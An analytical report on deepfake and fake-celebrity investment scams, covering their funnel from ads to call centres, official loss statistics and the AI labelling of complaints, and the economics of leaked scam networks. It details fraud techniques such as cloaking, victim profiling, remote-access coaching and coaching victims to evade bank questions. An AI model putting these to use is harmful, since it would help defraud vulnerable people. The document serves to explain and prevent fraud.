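# Fake-celebrity investment scams: what generative AI changes and which countermeasures reduce losses

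## How does a fake-celebrity investment scam work?

In a fake-celebrity investment scam, criminals invent a famous person's endorsement to sell an investment that does not exist. The supposed investment is usually a platform for trading cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to one another without a bank. In *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, victims told Stocks, Mannering and colleagues (2025) that the ads used the faces of Elon Musk, the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the actor Ryan Reynolds and the racing driver Fernando Alonso, among many others.

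For years, scammers faked endorsements with a photograph and made-up quotations. They now also use generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound and video on request, to create or alter an image, voice recording or video so that a real person appears to recommend an investment. The result is a synthetic endorsement, commonly called a deepfake.

The scam takes two forms. In the longer one, the fake endorsement only gets people to leave a phone number, and call-centre salespeople then persuade them to invest over weeks or months. In the shorter one, the criminals fake a livestream and ask viewers to send cryptocurrency on the spot.

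### The ad and the form

The case of Annika Gustafson, a retired journalist in her late sixties in northern Sweden, includes nearly every stage of the long form of the scam. The European Press Prize's *Scam empire* describes her case. It is the text of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, and its media partners, who used leaked files from two call-centre groups.

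In October 2023 Gustafson needed dental work that she could not afford. On Facebook she saw an ad made to look like a news story, claiming that a famous Swedish television host had found a way to earn money while asleep. She thought it was a hoax. Then she saw that a journalist at Aftonbladet, a large Swedish newspaper, had supposedly checked the scheme, and she thought, why not? The ad used the reputations of both the host and the newspaper, and by her own account the newspaper's persuaded her.

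These articles follow a formula. Stocks and colleagues found one in the leaked files under the logo of Canada's CTV News. In it, the actor Sandra Oh reveals a secret money-making platform to the talk-show host Stephen Colbert and helps him sign up on air. The profits arrive within 20 minutes, and a regulator then shuts down the show. Below the article were instructions for signing up and a link to a registration form. In a similar article, the Bank of England is suing the British television presenter Ben Fogle for giving the secret away. The supposed suppression gives readers a reason why they have never heard of the platform, and it probably also makes genuine official warnings easier to dismiss.

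A synthetic endorsement can replace the article or supplement it. One British victim traced the loss of at least £25,000 to a video of Fogle trading. In the summer of 2025, Judy Skene, an 86-year-old in Ontario, saw a Facebook ad with a deepfake of Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister. She understood from the ad that the Bank of Canada would back an investment of 350 Canadian dollars (Foran, 2026, *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam*).

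The link in the ad or article leads to a landing page, a simple web page designed to collect names and phone numbers. Many landing pages advertise trading software that supposedly makes money by itself, under names such as Bitcoin 360 AI or Quantum AI. AI is a selling point here, whether or not anyone used it to make the ad. Anyone who fills in the form becomes a lead, a person whose contact details others then sell on.

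### Who sells the lead

An affiliate, rather than the call centre that phoned Gustafson, had placed the ad. Affiliates are outside marketers who earn a commission for each lead who deposits money. They mostly buy ordinary advertising space on social media, so the platforms also earn money from the scam, according to an OCCRP explainer on mediastreet.ie. Affiliates also use cloaking, showing a harmless page to reviewers and the scam page to intended victims.

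A lead broker may operate between the affiliates and the call centre. *THE HUNT*, a report by Qurium, a digital-forensics non-profit that worked on the same leak, describes a broker that ran a kind of marketplace where affiliates could look up which countries and languages the call centre wanted. The broker's software recorded which affiliate had brought in each person, so that the right affiliate could claim the commission, and sent the person's details directly to the call centre's customer database. The landing pages had deliberately generic names, which hid about 40 brands under which the call centres traded. Removing a landing page would not have affected those brands.

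Sources disagree about how much the affiliates know. The European Press Prize text reports no evidence that the marketing firms knew they were serving scammers, though it lists warning signs, such as unlicensed platforms and unusually high commissions. Qurium says they do know, citing the invented endorsements, the cloaking and the payment in cryptocurrency. The cloaking shows at least that an affiliate expects the ad to fail an honest review, but it does not prove that the affiliate knows what happens on the phone afterwards.

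### The call centre

The first call comes within a day, and often within minutes, from a conversion agent, usually a junior employee with a script. The agent asks about age, occupation, salary and trading experience. These sound like a broker's routine questions, but according to Qurium's *THE MILKING*, they serve to find out how much money the victim has. The agent soon stopped contacting one 21-year-old, presumably because the person had too little money, while people over 80 stayed on the list. The agent also has the victim upload an identity document and a utility bill, as a real broker would.

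If the agent succeeds, the call ends with the victim's first deposit, typically about 250 dollars, which triggers the affiliate's commission. Gustafson paid it to join "Golden Currencies", a platform that had a logo and a motto, but reporters could find no company behind it. People in the trade call it a "conversion" when someone moves from one step of the scam to the next, and the conversion rate is the share of people at a given step who do so.

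A second man phoned minutes later. He introduced himself as "Anthony Adams", a senior financial adviser in Britain, but he was a retention agent in Tbilisi, Georgia, whose task was to get as much money out of her as possible. Reporters found a doctored British passport on his computer. Its AI-generated picture was the only clear use of AI in her case. He called her "dear", asked what she would do with her profits, and sometimes rang several times a day. He also had her install a remote-access program that let him watch her screen and guide her through the platform click by click.

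The call centre could show any figures it wanted on that platform. On the first call, Gustafson had already "earned" 19 dollars. In January 2024, Adams offered her a supposedly risk-free deal in Tesla shares for 2,500 dollars, when she had only 650 available. She found the money, and three days later her account showed 6,288 dollars. Nobody had bought any Tesla shares, and their price was falling that month. But she could judge only by the balance on the screen, so each larger payment seemed to follow a success. The next supposed investment, in Bitcoin, was far beyond her means, so Adams filled in loan applications for her until a Swedish lender agreed to lend about 9,000 euros.

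Skene's case followed the same pattern, but she had more to lose. After her first payment, a caller told her that it had tripled. Over the following months she put in everything she had, including $300,000 from a mortgage on her condominium, and lost about $900,000. Gustafson's and Skene's totals differ widely, which is why the economics of the scam depend on victim value, the average total that a depositor pays in before stopping.

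### Moving the money

A call centre cannot simply give out its own bank account, so it relies on payment handlers: online banks and payment services, crypto exchanges (companies that swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency), and chains of shell companies with stand-in owners. Some of these are legitimate businesses that scammers exploit. Others seem to exist largely to serve scammers, such as a firm that wrote false invoices and offered shell companies with bank accounts.

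Adams first had Gustafson open an account with Wise, an online money-transfer service, but her payment was blocked. He then told her to wire the money from her bank to an obscure crypto exchange, and rehearsed with her what to say if the bank asked questions. He also warned her that bank staff might call the investment a scam because banks dislike losing deposits. The bank apparently let the payment through without asking anything.

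A transfer that the victim makes personally after being deceived is an authorised push payment. These payments are hard for a bank to stop because the customer is genuine, has logged in properly and wants to send the money. The scammer may also have taught the customer to distrust the bank's advice.

### The blocked withdrawal and the "recovery"

Gustafson ran out of money and asked to withdraw the 74,000 euros she believed she had made. She then received an official-looking notice that the transaction had raised a suspicion of money laundering and that she would have to make another large payment to release it. When she told Adams that she was considering suicide, he encouraged her to borrow from relatives, friends or neighbours.

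When a victim asks to withdraw money, other agents invent taxes, commissions or technical faults. Qurium found that, whatever the pretext, they demand that the victim pay in more to get anything out. Once there is nothing left to take, the scammers may stop replying. Skene heard nothing more after her final payment.

Scammers target some victims again with a recovery scam. They pose as police, tax officials, lawyers or staff of the Financial Action Task Force, a real intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. They tell victims that the investment was a fraud and that the authorities have secured the money, then ask for a deposit or fee to return it. The callers may not belong to the original gang, because call centres trade data on people who have already lost money. Qurium judged that the recovery department it studied earned little because its targets had no funds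 and little trust left.

### The same scheme before generative AI

OCCRP's *Down the Bitcoin Funnel* (2020) described almost every stage above two years before ChatGPT was released. The reporters analysed 800,000 leaked ads from Ads Inc., a San Diego marketing firm. The ads were invented news stories, many featuring celebrities. Most had nothing to do with investments, but almost 15,000 promoted fake cryptocurrency schemes. Those ads appeared in 11 languages and used false endorsements from dozens of celebrities. By mid-2019, crypto had become the firm's most profitable line.

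To see where such ads led, reporters signed up on 20 pages that promised automatic trading software. Each time, they were put in touch with one or more investment brokers and never heard of the software again. When one reporter asked about it, the broker said it was "just marketing". Some of the brokers were criminals, but others held licences and sold real, if very risky, products. The same invented news therefore brought customers to both frauds and dubious but legal businesses.

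Ingrid Hernvall, a ceramic artist in Stockholm, read one of these stories, about two Swedish television personalities and a Bitcoin opportunity. Her daughter tried it first and seemed to make money. Hernvall then invested the proceeds of her house and lost over 300,000 dollars in four months. Gustafson's case three years later was nearly the same, apart from the sums.

More than one gang has worked this way. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* describes a Ukrainian operation that used Facebook ads, a small first investment, fake profits, refused withdrawals and a "retention" desk. *Behind the scam* (Peigné, Dragojlo and McNamara, 2025) traces a suspected network in Belgrade whose victims go back to 2017. One of them, a Scottish builder, signed up in 2018 on a site that falsely claimed the endorsement of the television show *Dragons' Den*, paid in £25,000, and saw the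 balance rise to £130,000 before it disappeared.

The scam is therefore possible without generative AI. The effect of AI must appear at particular steps, for instance in the cost of making an ad or in how many viewers leave a phone number.

### The short form: a livestream that doubles your money

The livestream variant needs no leads, affiliate commissions or call centre. *Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (Vakilinia, 2022) describes how it worked when scammers still used genuine footage. They streamed an old recording of a famous person on YouTube and added a giveaway announcement, which promised to send back double whatever viewers sent to a wallet address (the string of characters that identifies a crypto wallet). Viewers who sent cryptocurrency got nothing back.

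Scammers can use AI to make a celebrity appear to deliver the offer. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) examined a June 2024 livestream in which a synthetic Musk, in an oddly halting voice, promised "automatic doubling" to those who acted promptly. An on-screen QR code led viewers to the scammers' wallets, and the scammers took in more than $50,000 in two hours.

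Timing matters more in this version of the scam than in the long form. Colliander (2026) reports in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* that on 15 October 2026, while Tesla was presenting its new Roadster, scammers ran a stream that imitated the company's own broadcast. The crypto exchange Coinbase says in *Consumer Protection Tuesday* that the stream drew more than 500,000 viewers, and that within about two hours hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to send the scammers millions of dollars, most of which it stopped.

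Giveaway streams have no retention agent to persuade victims to pay again. The measurement study *Give and Take* (2024) linked 638 payments to such streams on YouTube, from 399 senders, an average of fewer than two payments each. Large transfers from a few people supplied much of the income, and the scammers reach a very wide audience in the hope of finding such people.

Some schemes fall between the two forms. Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* describes fake newspaper screenshots about the YouTube star MrBeast that lead to sham crypto casinos. The casinos show visitors "winnings" on arrival, then ask for card details and deposits. This scheme uses a fake article and a fake balance, but no phone calls.

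### Two neighbouring frauds

Romance-led investment fraud often ends on the same kind of fake trading platform, but it starts with a private message. A stranger makes contact through a dating app or a text supposedly sent to the wrong number, wins the victim's affection, and only later brings up an investment. Stone (2026), in *Deepfake Crypto Scams*, describes a Hong Kong case in which victims had video calls with the woman they were writing to, whose face was made by AI. Both kinds of fraud can use a celebrity's identity. The woman in TechRadar's *She thought she was dating Jon Bon Jovi* believed she was in a relationship with the singer, whereas Skene answered an investment ad. The difference matters for prevention because an advertising platform that checks its advertisers can stop the ad but not a private message.

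In the other related fraud, criminals imitate a company executive on a video call and tell an employee to transfer money. They offer no investment, and the employee complies because the order seems to come from a superior.

Official descriptions do not always separate fake-celebrity scams from other investment fraud. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime, which Stone quotes, groups AI-generated voices and videos of "celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" under investment fraud, so a loss figure for investment fraud covers more than celebrity ads.

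## How much money is lost, and how much of the loss involves AI?

Nobody publishes a total for fake-celebrity investment scams. Police, regulators and banks count investment fraud as a whole, and among the main official sources only the FBI separates out complaints that mention AI. Any figure for this scam has to be estimated from broader totals, which measure different things.

In the United States, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, each collect complaints from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) covers complaints about scams that began on social media, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives the FTC's total for all investment scams. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual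 Fraud Report 2026* (2026) compiles the records of banks and other payment firms, while the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud* is based on victims' reports to the national reporting service.

| Source | What it counts | Investment fraud in 2025 | Part linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime | $8.65 billion | $632 million, from complaints that mention AI |
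| FTC | Fraud reports from the public | $7.9 billion, of which $1.1 billion began on social media | No figure |
| UK Finance | Confirmed transfers that victims made themselves | £221.5 million | No figure |
| City of London Police | Victims' reports to the national service | £879.8 million | No figure |

### The FBI's AI label

The $8.65 billion comes from 72,984 complaints. The 4,356 that the FBI labelled "AI Related" made up about 6 per cent of the complaints and 7 per cent of the losses. The FBI applies this label to any complaint that mentions AI, without requiring evidence that the scammers used AI.

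Victims can report only the AI they noticed. In Annika Gustafson's case, the only clear trace of AI was the passport picture on the scammer's computer, so someone in her position would have had little reason to mention AI in a complaint. The same is true of a victim who mistook a cloned voice for the real one, or who messaged a salesperson whose replies came from a chatbot. The $632 million is therefore a minimum estimate of losses to investment fraud in which AI played some part.

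The figure is only an approximate minimum, because the label can also include cases in which AI featured only in the sales pitch. A victim who complained about supposed trading software such as Quantum AI would have mentioned AI, even if people wrote the ad and made all the calls. Nobody has published a count of such cases.

The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap does not prove it, because the figures would be the same if scammers had used AI in only 7 per cent of cases and every victim had spotted it.

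Victims who mentioned AI lost about $145,000 per complaint, compared with $117,000 in other investment complaints. People who lost more may write fuller accounts or look harder into what happened to them, and either would make them more likely to mention AI, so the difference doesn't establish that AI makes the scam more effective.

The label is also new. The FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024, so these data can't show whether AI-linked losses rose. The first-year figures also seem inconsistent. One table lists 7,623 complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, but another table that appears to describe the same overlap lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million.

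### The much larger crypto total

Another approach is to study a kind of fraud that is likely to involve AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to establish whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful. They borrowed the epidemiological principle of estimating the number of people harmed separately from the number exposed. Losses can grow because each scam works better or because more people see scams, and a raw count cannot distinguish the two.

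The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. A software search of the database found 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Estimates of the number of victims ranged from 13 to 1,101 in 2024 and from 23 to 970,166 in 2025. The database is nearly useless for counting victims because some entries describe one person and others describe a whole wave of fraud.

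Mengesha and colleagues therefore turned to the FBI's figures and discussed a much larger category, cryptocurrency investment fraud, with about 62,000 complaints and $7.28 billion in losses in 2025. That is 84 per cent of all the investment fraud reported to the bureau. They chose it because, they write, the FBI associates this type of fraud with AI-generated media. (The FBI's own report has two totals for the category, $7.228 billion and $7.278 billion, with the same number of complaints. The difference is too small to matter here.)

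The crypto-investment fraud category is a poor match for fake-celebrity scams. The FBI attributes this fraud largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, which use trafficked people as forced labour and find victims through text messages and dating apps as well as ads. The call centres that phoned people like Gustafson were in Georgia, Ukraine and Serbia. Much of the $7.28 billion was therefore lost to scams that don't rely on celebrities. The category also excludes some victims of fake endorsements, because they believed they were buying shares. The FBI describes AI-made videos of celebrities in connection with "investment clubs", online groups that promote supposed opportunities. It put losses to these clubs at about $160 million, which includes cases that didn't involve AI.

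The $632 million is not limited to fake endorsements either. The first use of AI the FBI lists under investment scams is generating thousands of different conversations with potential victims. A complaint about a chatbot gets the same label as one about a fake Elon Musk.

After reviewing these figures, Mengesha and colleagues classed the trend as "unclassifiable". They thought that losses and exposure had both probably risen, and guessed that exposure had risen faster, which would mean that people who encountered such a scam had become less likely to fall for it. They had little support for that guess, because their evidence on exposure was mostly security companies' counts of deepfakes and attempted attacks, few of which concerned investment ads.

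### Did AI cause the rise?

Losses have clearly grown, and AI is an obvious suspect. The official explanations are more mundane.

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, about eight times as much as in 2020. Shopping scams were the most common type, but investment scams took the most money, $1.1 billion. The FTC explains that social media lets scammers reach billions of people at very little cost, and that anyone who buys ads can target them by age, interests or shopping habits, as a real business would. Its analysis does not mention AI.

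The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Reported losses rose from $261 million in 2020 to $789 million in 2021 and $1.2 billion in 2022, then to $1.5 billion, $1.9 billion and $2.1 billion over the next three years. About half of the increase had happened by the end of 2022, when OpenAI had just released ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) dates the surge to the start of the pandemic. AI may have contributed to the slower growth since 2022, but these totals cannot show whether it did. The 2025 figure is a little low because the agency collected no reports during that year's government shutdown.

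In British bank data, by contrast, losses to investment scams fell from £171.7 million in 2021 to £107.8 million in 2023, then doubled to £221.5 million in 2025, rising 40 per cent in that last year alone. This timing fits an AI explanation better, since convincing fakes became cheap to make between 2023 and 2025. MoneyWeek's *Fraudsters stole over £200 million in investment fraud* makes that connection, saying that scams shot up "as AI makes it easier for fraudsters to target you".

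In its analysis of the data, UK Finance also cites fraudulent adverts and social media posts that promise large returns as a reason. The report's claims about AI come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology and partnered on the publication. The companies describe AI-written impersonation scams and deepfakes used to open bank accounts, but give no loss figure for either.

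UK Finance's figures do not show how many investment fraud victims came from an ad. Banks ask victims of authorised push payment fraud where it began, but UK Finance publishes the answers for all such fraud together. For 24 per cent of the money lost in 2025, the banks could not establish an origin, up from 4 per cent in 2022. Banks also record a loss only when they confirm the fraud, and a victim may take years to realise that an investment was fake. Some of the increase recorded in 2025 therefore belongs to earlier years, when the fakes were cruder.

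The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which oversees advertising in Britain, comes closest to counting the fakes themselves. According to its *A year in scams*, the ASA received 2,589 reports of possible scam ads in 2025 and issued 169 alerts asking platforms to remove ads. Ten of those alerts concerned deepfake videos, all promoting cryptocurrency scams. Many more of the ads and websites appeared to use AI in other ways, such as fake news footage or portraits of company owners who do not exist.

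Ten out of 169 is about 6 per cent, close to the share of the FBI's investment complaints that mention AI, but this is probably a coincidence. The ASA relies on reports from the public, and its alerts also cover clothes and weight-loss pills. Alert counts also measure activity rather than losses. Platforms confirmed removal within 48 hours in 96 per cent of cases, up from 70 per cent in 2024, which gives some indication of how quickly they respond to the regulator but doesn't show how much money people had already sent.

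### Under-reporting and double counting

For the same year and type of crime, the British police total is about four times the banks' total. UK Finance includes only confirmed cases in which a customer of a contributing firm made a transfer. The City of London Police received 34,673 reports, more than twice the banks' 14,893 cases, and the average loss was also higher, at £25,612. The police total presumably includes money sent by card or through firms outside the banks' data, and it relies on victims' own accounts of their losses. The police describe deepfake endorsements as a growing method but have not counted them.

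Neither total is the amount that victims finally lost. The banks' figure of £221.5 million includes £106.5 million, or 48 per cent, that victims got back.

Many victims do not report fraud. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of people who experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles consumer complaints. Mengesha and colleagues use this rate to suggest that the number of victims could be about 20 times the number of complaints. That would mean 1.24 million victims of crypto-investment fraud in 2025.

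The multiplier is a bad fit for large losses. It comes from surveys done between 2005 and 2017, and someone who has lost a house deposit is surely more likely to complain than someone who has paid for a useless diet pill. Applying it to money would turn $8.65 billion of investment fraud into about $180 billion. That is more than the $148.2 billion that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates for all online crime against Americans, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

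The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also an adjusted FBI figure. The federation's total for online crime is about seven times the losses reported to the FBI, and $6.3 billion is about seven times the $893 million that the FBI linked to AI across all types of crime. The federation seems to assume that victims who notice AI report too few of their losses to the same degree as everyone else. beSpacific writes that AI fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's overall total already includes its AI cases, so adding them would count the same money twice.

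Adding the FBI's category totals together can count the same loss more than once. The bureau assigns each complaint a single crime type and then attaches any labels that apply, so one complaint can appear under investment fraud, cryptocurrency and AI. Victims reported $1.4 billion of losses in recovery scams involving cryptocurrency, but the bureau warns that this sum may include what they had lost in the original fraud. Americans can also complain to both federal agencies, so adding the two agencies' totals could count some losses twice.

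Changes in how people report fraud can also look like changes in crime. Britain replaced its national reporting service, Action Fraud, in December 2025. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, which gives victims a good reason to report it. Each complaint in the American data has a single crime type, so a fake-celebrity investment scam may be recorded as romance fraud if the supposed celebrity also courted the victim.

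### Testing a company's estimate

An estimate by the cybersecurity company Surfshark appears to show how much of the loss involves AI. Surfshark put losses to deepfake fraud at more than $1.1 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. According to IT-Online, it attributed 80 per cent of all deepfake losses to fake famous people promoting investments, with $886 million of such losses on social media.

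IT-Online does not explain Surfshark's method, including which countries it covered, how it established that a video was fake, or whether the losses came from complaints, court records or news stories. Surfshark seems to have tallied individual cases, because it could sort losses by platform and by the victim's sex, and the article mentions particular victims of a fake Brad Pitt. If so, its total would rise whenever journalists wrote about more deepfakes, and a few very large cases could dominate it. The incident-database search described above had the same problem.

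The main category, fake celebrities and experts promoting investments, is also unclear. IT-Online's example is the engineering firm Arup, where an employee paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfaked finance chief, but nobody in that case promoted an investment. Either Surfshark defined the category too loosely or the article misdescribed it.

Comparing losses by platform raises more doubt. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) gives federal figures of $794 million lost to all types of scam on Facebook and $234 million on Instagram. Surfshark puts deepfake losses at $491 million on Facebook, but at less than $36 million on Instagram, TikTok, Threads and other smaller platforms combined. If all the victims were American, deepfakes would account for 62 per cent of Facebook's scam losses and at most 15 per cent of Instagram's.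 Meta owns both platforms, and it is hard to see why scammers would use deepfakes so differently on them. A few large Facebook cases would explain the gap more easily.

Surfshark may have included victims in other countries, so the comparison does not refute its $1.1 billion estimate. But without a method, neither the estimate nor the threefold rise in a year can be confirmed. The FTC's figure of the same size is separate and covers investment scams on social media, with or without AI.

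### What range can be defended

Reported US investment losses that involved AI in some way were between roughly $0.6 billion and $7.3 billion in 2025. The lower figure is accurate only if victims noticed every use of AI. The upper figure counts every crypto-investment case as involving AI and no other cases, so the true total could be higher if scammers also used AI in other investment scams.

The correct figure within that range depends mostly on how "involves AI" is defined. If the term covers any scam in which the scammer once used a chatbot to translate a message, a figure near the top is plausible. If it covers only scams in which AI made the endorsement that drew the victim in, the figure must be much lower, and no source gives a firm minimum.

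The closest available figure for losses to AI-generated celebrity endorsements is the $1.1 billion that Americans reported losing to investment scams that began on social media, where most of these ads run. That figure includes many scams that involved no celebrity and no AI, and it also leaves out some victims. The five main contact methods, from social media to email, account for about $5.5 billion of reported losses across all types of scam, but investment scams alone cost $7.9 billion. At least $2.4 billion of investment losses therefore cannot be traced to any of the five methods, and some of those losses may well have begun with an ad on Facebook.

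Under-reporting would mean that actual losses are higher than all of these sums by an unknown amount. The lack of earlier data is a more serious obstacle to testing countermeasures. There is no official count of AI-linked losses before 2025, so a before-and-after comparison has to use investment fraud as a whole, where other changes could mask even a large fall in synthetic endorsements.

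## What does a scam operation spend and earn per victim?

National totals cover only victims' losses. The best evidence on what the criminals spend is the leak that exposed Annika Gustafson's case, because both call-centre networks in it kept detailed accounts. An anonymous source gave the files to the Swedish broadcaster SVT. Reporters from SVT, OCCRP, Qurium and about 30 other partners examined them for more than six months and published their findings in March 2025 as Scam Empire.

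The smaller network, A.K. Group, had three offices in Tbilisi and about 85 staff in April 2024. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* reports that it received $35.3 million between May 2022 and February 2025, and the European Press Prize text lists 6,179 paying clients. The larger one, which Qurium calls the Sapphire Network, had at least seven offices in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus, and at least 480 staff in August 2023. It took more than $247 million from nearly 27,000 people between January 2021 and December 2024. Reporters found no evidence that the same people controlled both networks, but the two used similar scripts and some of the same suppliers.

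### The formula

The profit on a batch of leads can be written as:

Profit = leads × conversion rate × (victim value kept − commission) − staff − telephony − payment fees

The conversion rate here is the share of leads who make a first deposit, and "victim value kept" is victim value minus what the depositor withdraws.

About 1 lead in 14 made a first deposit of about 250 dollars, and each of these deposits earned the affiliate about 1,000 dollars. Victims withdrew about 2 per cent of what they paid in. Qurium took several of these numbers from the Sapphire Network's records.

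Daily Maverick's *Scam Empire (Part One)* (2025), an analysis of the same leak by the South African investigative group amaBhungane, puts withdrawals at 3 per cent, or $7 million out of $247 million. The difference is probably due to four of the network's trading platforms, which belonged to companies with South African licences and whose clients withdrew about 10 per cent. These platforms brought in only $18.5 million, so they raise the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

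The remaining 98 per cent is closer to revenue than to "pure profit", as Qurium calls it, because the network still has to pay its affiliates, its staff and the firms that move the money.

### A thousand leads

If 1 in 14 leads makes a deposit, a thousand leads produce about 71 depositors. Their first deposits total $17,750, but the network pays affiliates $71,000 in commission for them. It has therefore lost more than $53,000, before wages, by the time the trade counts these people as conversions.

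The network loses about $750 on each victim who stops after the first payment. Daily Maverick also concludes from the leaked prices that scammers probably lose money on small one-time investors. The profit has to come from victims who keep paying, and the table shows how much it varies with victim value.

| Average paid in per depositor | Where the figure comes from | Takings from 71 depositors | Left after withdrawals and commission |
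|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | Everyone stops after the first deposit | $17,750 | Loss of $54,000 |
| $5,700 | A.K. Group's total divided by its clients | $405,000 | $326,000 |
| $9,150 | Sapphire Network's total divided by its clients | $650,000 | $566,000 |
| $14,000 | Qurium's expected value | $994,000 | $903,000 |

### How much does the average victim pay?

Qurium explains the high commission by saying that the scammers expect an average of "not less than" $14,000 from each victim, but the networks' own totals give lower averages. Reporters found that the Sapphire Network took $247 million from 27,000 people, or about $9,100 each. A.K. Group's average is lower still.

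Timing may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Many victims stay in contact with an agent for six months or more, so people who joined late in 2024 had probably not finished paying when the records ended. If a fifth of the Sapphire Network's victims had by then paid only half of what they eventually would, the final average would be about $10,200.

The $14,000 average may instead leave out people who paid only once. The two figures would then agree if about 65 per cent of depositors paid again and averaged $14,000, while the rest stopped at $250. Qurium doesn't say that it calculated the average this way. The records may also be missing some payments, since the published totals are minimums.

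Daily Maverick's analysis allows a rough check by another method. In 2024, half of all deposits were first deposits, but follow-up payments made up 97 per cent of the money. If the average first deposit was $250, deposits totalled about $8,300 per new depositor. This figure is approximate because the 97 per cent is rounded and some of the follow-up money came from people who had joined in earlier years. It is much closer to $9,150 than to $14,000, so $9,150 is the better figure for the worked example.

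The same numbers suggest that many people stop early. If half of all deposits are first deposits, depositors make one follow-up deposit on average. For every person who made two, as Gustafson did, someone else must have stopped after the first deposit.

At the other extreme, one British man lost about $5 million to the Sapphire Network, as much as 546 average victims or the expected yield of more than 7,600 leads. Reporters also reached 206 people who said they had been scammed. Their confirmed losses totaled more than $20 million, or roughly $97,000 each, far above the average. Reporters may have looked first for the people who lost the most, and people who lost a few hundred dollars have less reason to talk to a journalist.

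How much a victim is worth also varies by market. One of the licensed South African brands sold to people in South America, which ranks below South Africa on the affiliates' price list. It took 64 million rand from at least 2,000 people in less than a year, or at most about $1,700 each. So some operations have very thin margins, even though the network's overall average is $9,150 per victim.

### Staff, phones and payment fees

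The published material contains no average wage for either network, only individual payments. A.K. Group's best agents made more than $20,000 in some months, in a country where the average monthly income is about $750. One Sapphire Network agent apparently received $130,000 in bonuses and a Rolex for the victim who lost $5 million.

Most staff cannot have earned close to $20,000 a month. That would be $240,000 a year, and A.K. Group took in about $12.5 million a year, or $147,000 per employee. *Scammers' Paradise?* (2026), a study of call centres across Eurasia by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), describes a similar divide in Ukraine. Recruits there are promised high salaries, but many leave after finding that the basic wage is low and the bonuses are hard to reach.

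This estimate assumes that the average employee costs $2,500 a month, including bonuses, which is not a leaked figure. The Sapphire Network gained about 6,750 depositors a year with a staff of 480, so gaining 71 depositors took about five people a year, at a cost of roughly $150,000. This is too high if the network was smaller in its early years, which is possible because the staff count is for a single month.

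Telephony is harder to separate from other running costs. amaBhungane traced payments to the firms that supplied the call centres with internet phone lines, but gives no total. It also found a report of the headquarters' spending, which lists about $17 million in payments, almost a third of it for salaries. The published account doesn't give the period the report covers. The non-salary payments would add about $30,000 per thousand leads if they covered all four years, or about $120,000 if they covered only one. The example uses the midpoint, $75,000, for phones, software, offices and everything else.

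These running costs include new trading brands, which the network needed regularly. *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) looked at ten brands that regulators had warned about. In the months after a warning, deposits typically fell to almost nothing, and then another brand took over. A warning could end a brand without doing much harm to the network, which only needed another name and website.

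Payment firms took a larger share than they would from an ordinary business. Some specialised providers charged 10 to 17 per cent, according to internal documents quoted by mediastreet.ie. At the midpoint of 13.5 per cent, the fees on $650,000 would be about $88,000. This is probably an overestimate, because victims also paid through other channels that may have been cheaper.

A thousand leads bring in about $650,000. After all these costs, the profit is about $253,000, which is 39 per cent of takings, or about $3,600 per depositor. A.K. Group takes less from each victim but has fewer staff per depositor, and the same method puts its profit at about $113,000 per thousand leads. The commission, conversion rate and takings are based on the leaked records, but the wage bill and running costs are much less certain.

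### Which input matters most?

The next table takes the Sapphire Network example and worsens one input at a time by a fifth, leaving the others alone.

| Input | In the example | Worsened by a fifth | Profit from 1,000 leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | $253,000 |
| Victim value | $9,150 | $7,320 | $143,000 |
| Conversion rate, lead to first deposit | 7.1% | 5.7% | $157,000 |
| Staff | $150,000 | $180,000 | $223,000 |
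| Payment fees | 13.5% | 16.2% | $235,000 |
| Phones, offices and other costs | $75,000 | $90,000 | $238,000 |
| Commission per depositor | $1,000 | $1,200 | $239,000 |
| Share withdrawn by victims | 2% | 2.4% | $250,000 |

Victim value and the conversion rate affect the network's profit far more than any single cost does. A 20 per cent fall in victim value would cut profit by 43 per cent, while a 20 per cent rise in commission would cut it by about 6 per cent. The network would break even if the average depositor paid in only about $4,900, if only 1 lead in 30 made a first deposit, or if commission rose to about $4,600 per depositor.

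The contrast is larger when each input varies over its real range. Victim value ranges from at most $1,700 at the South American brand to $14,000 in Qurium's figures. The published commissions vary by less than a factor of two, and moving the payment fee from one end of its range to the other changes the profit by only about $45,000.

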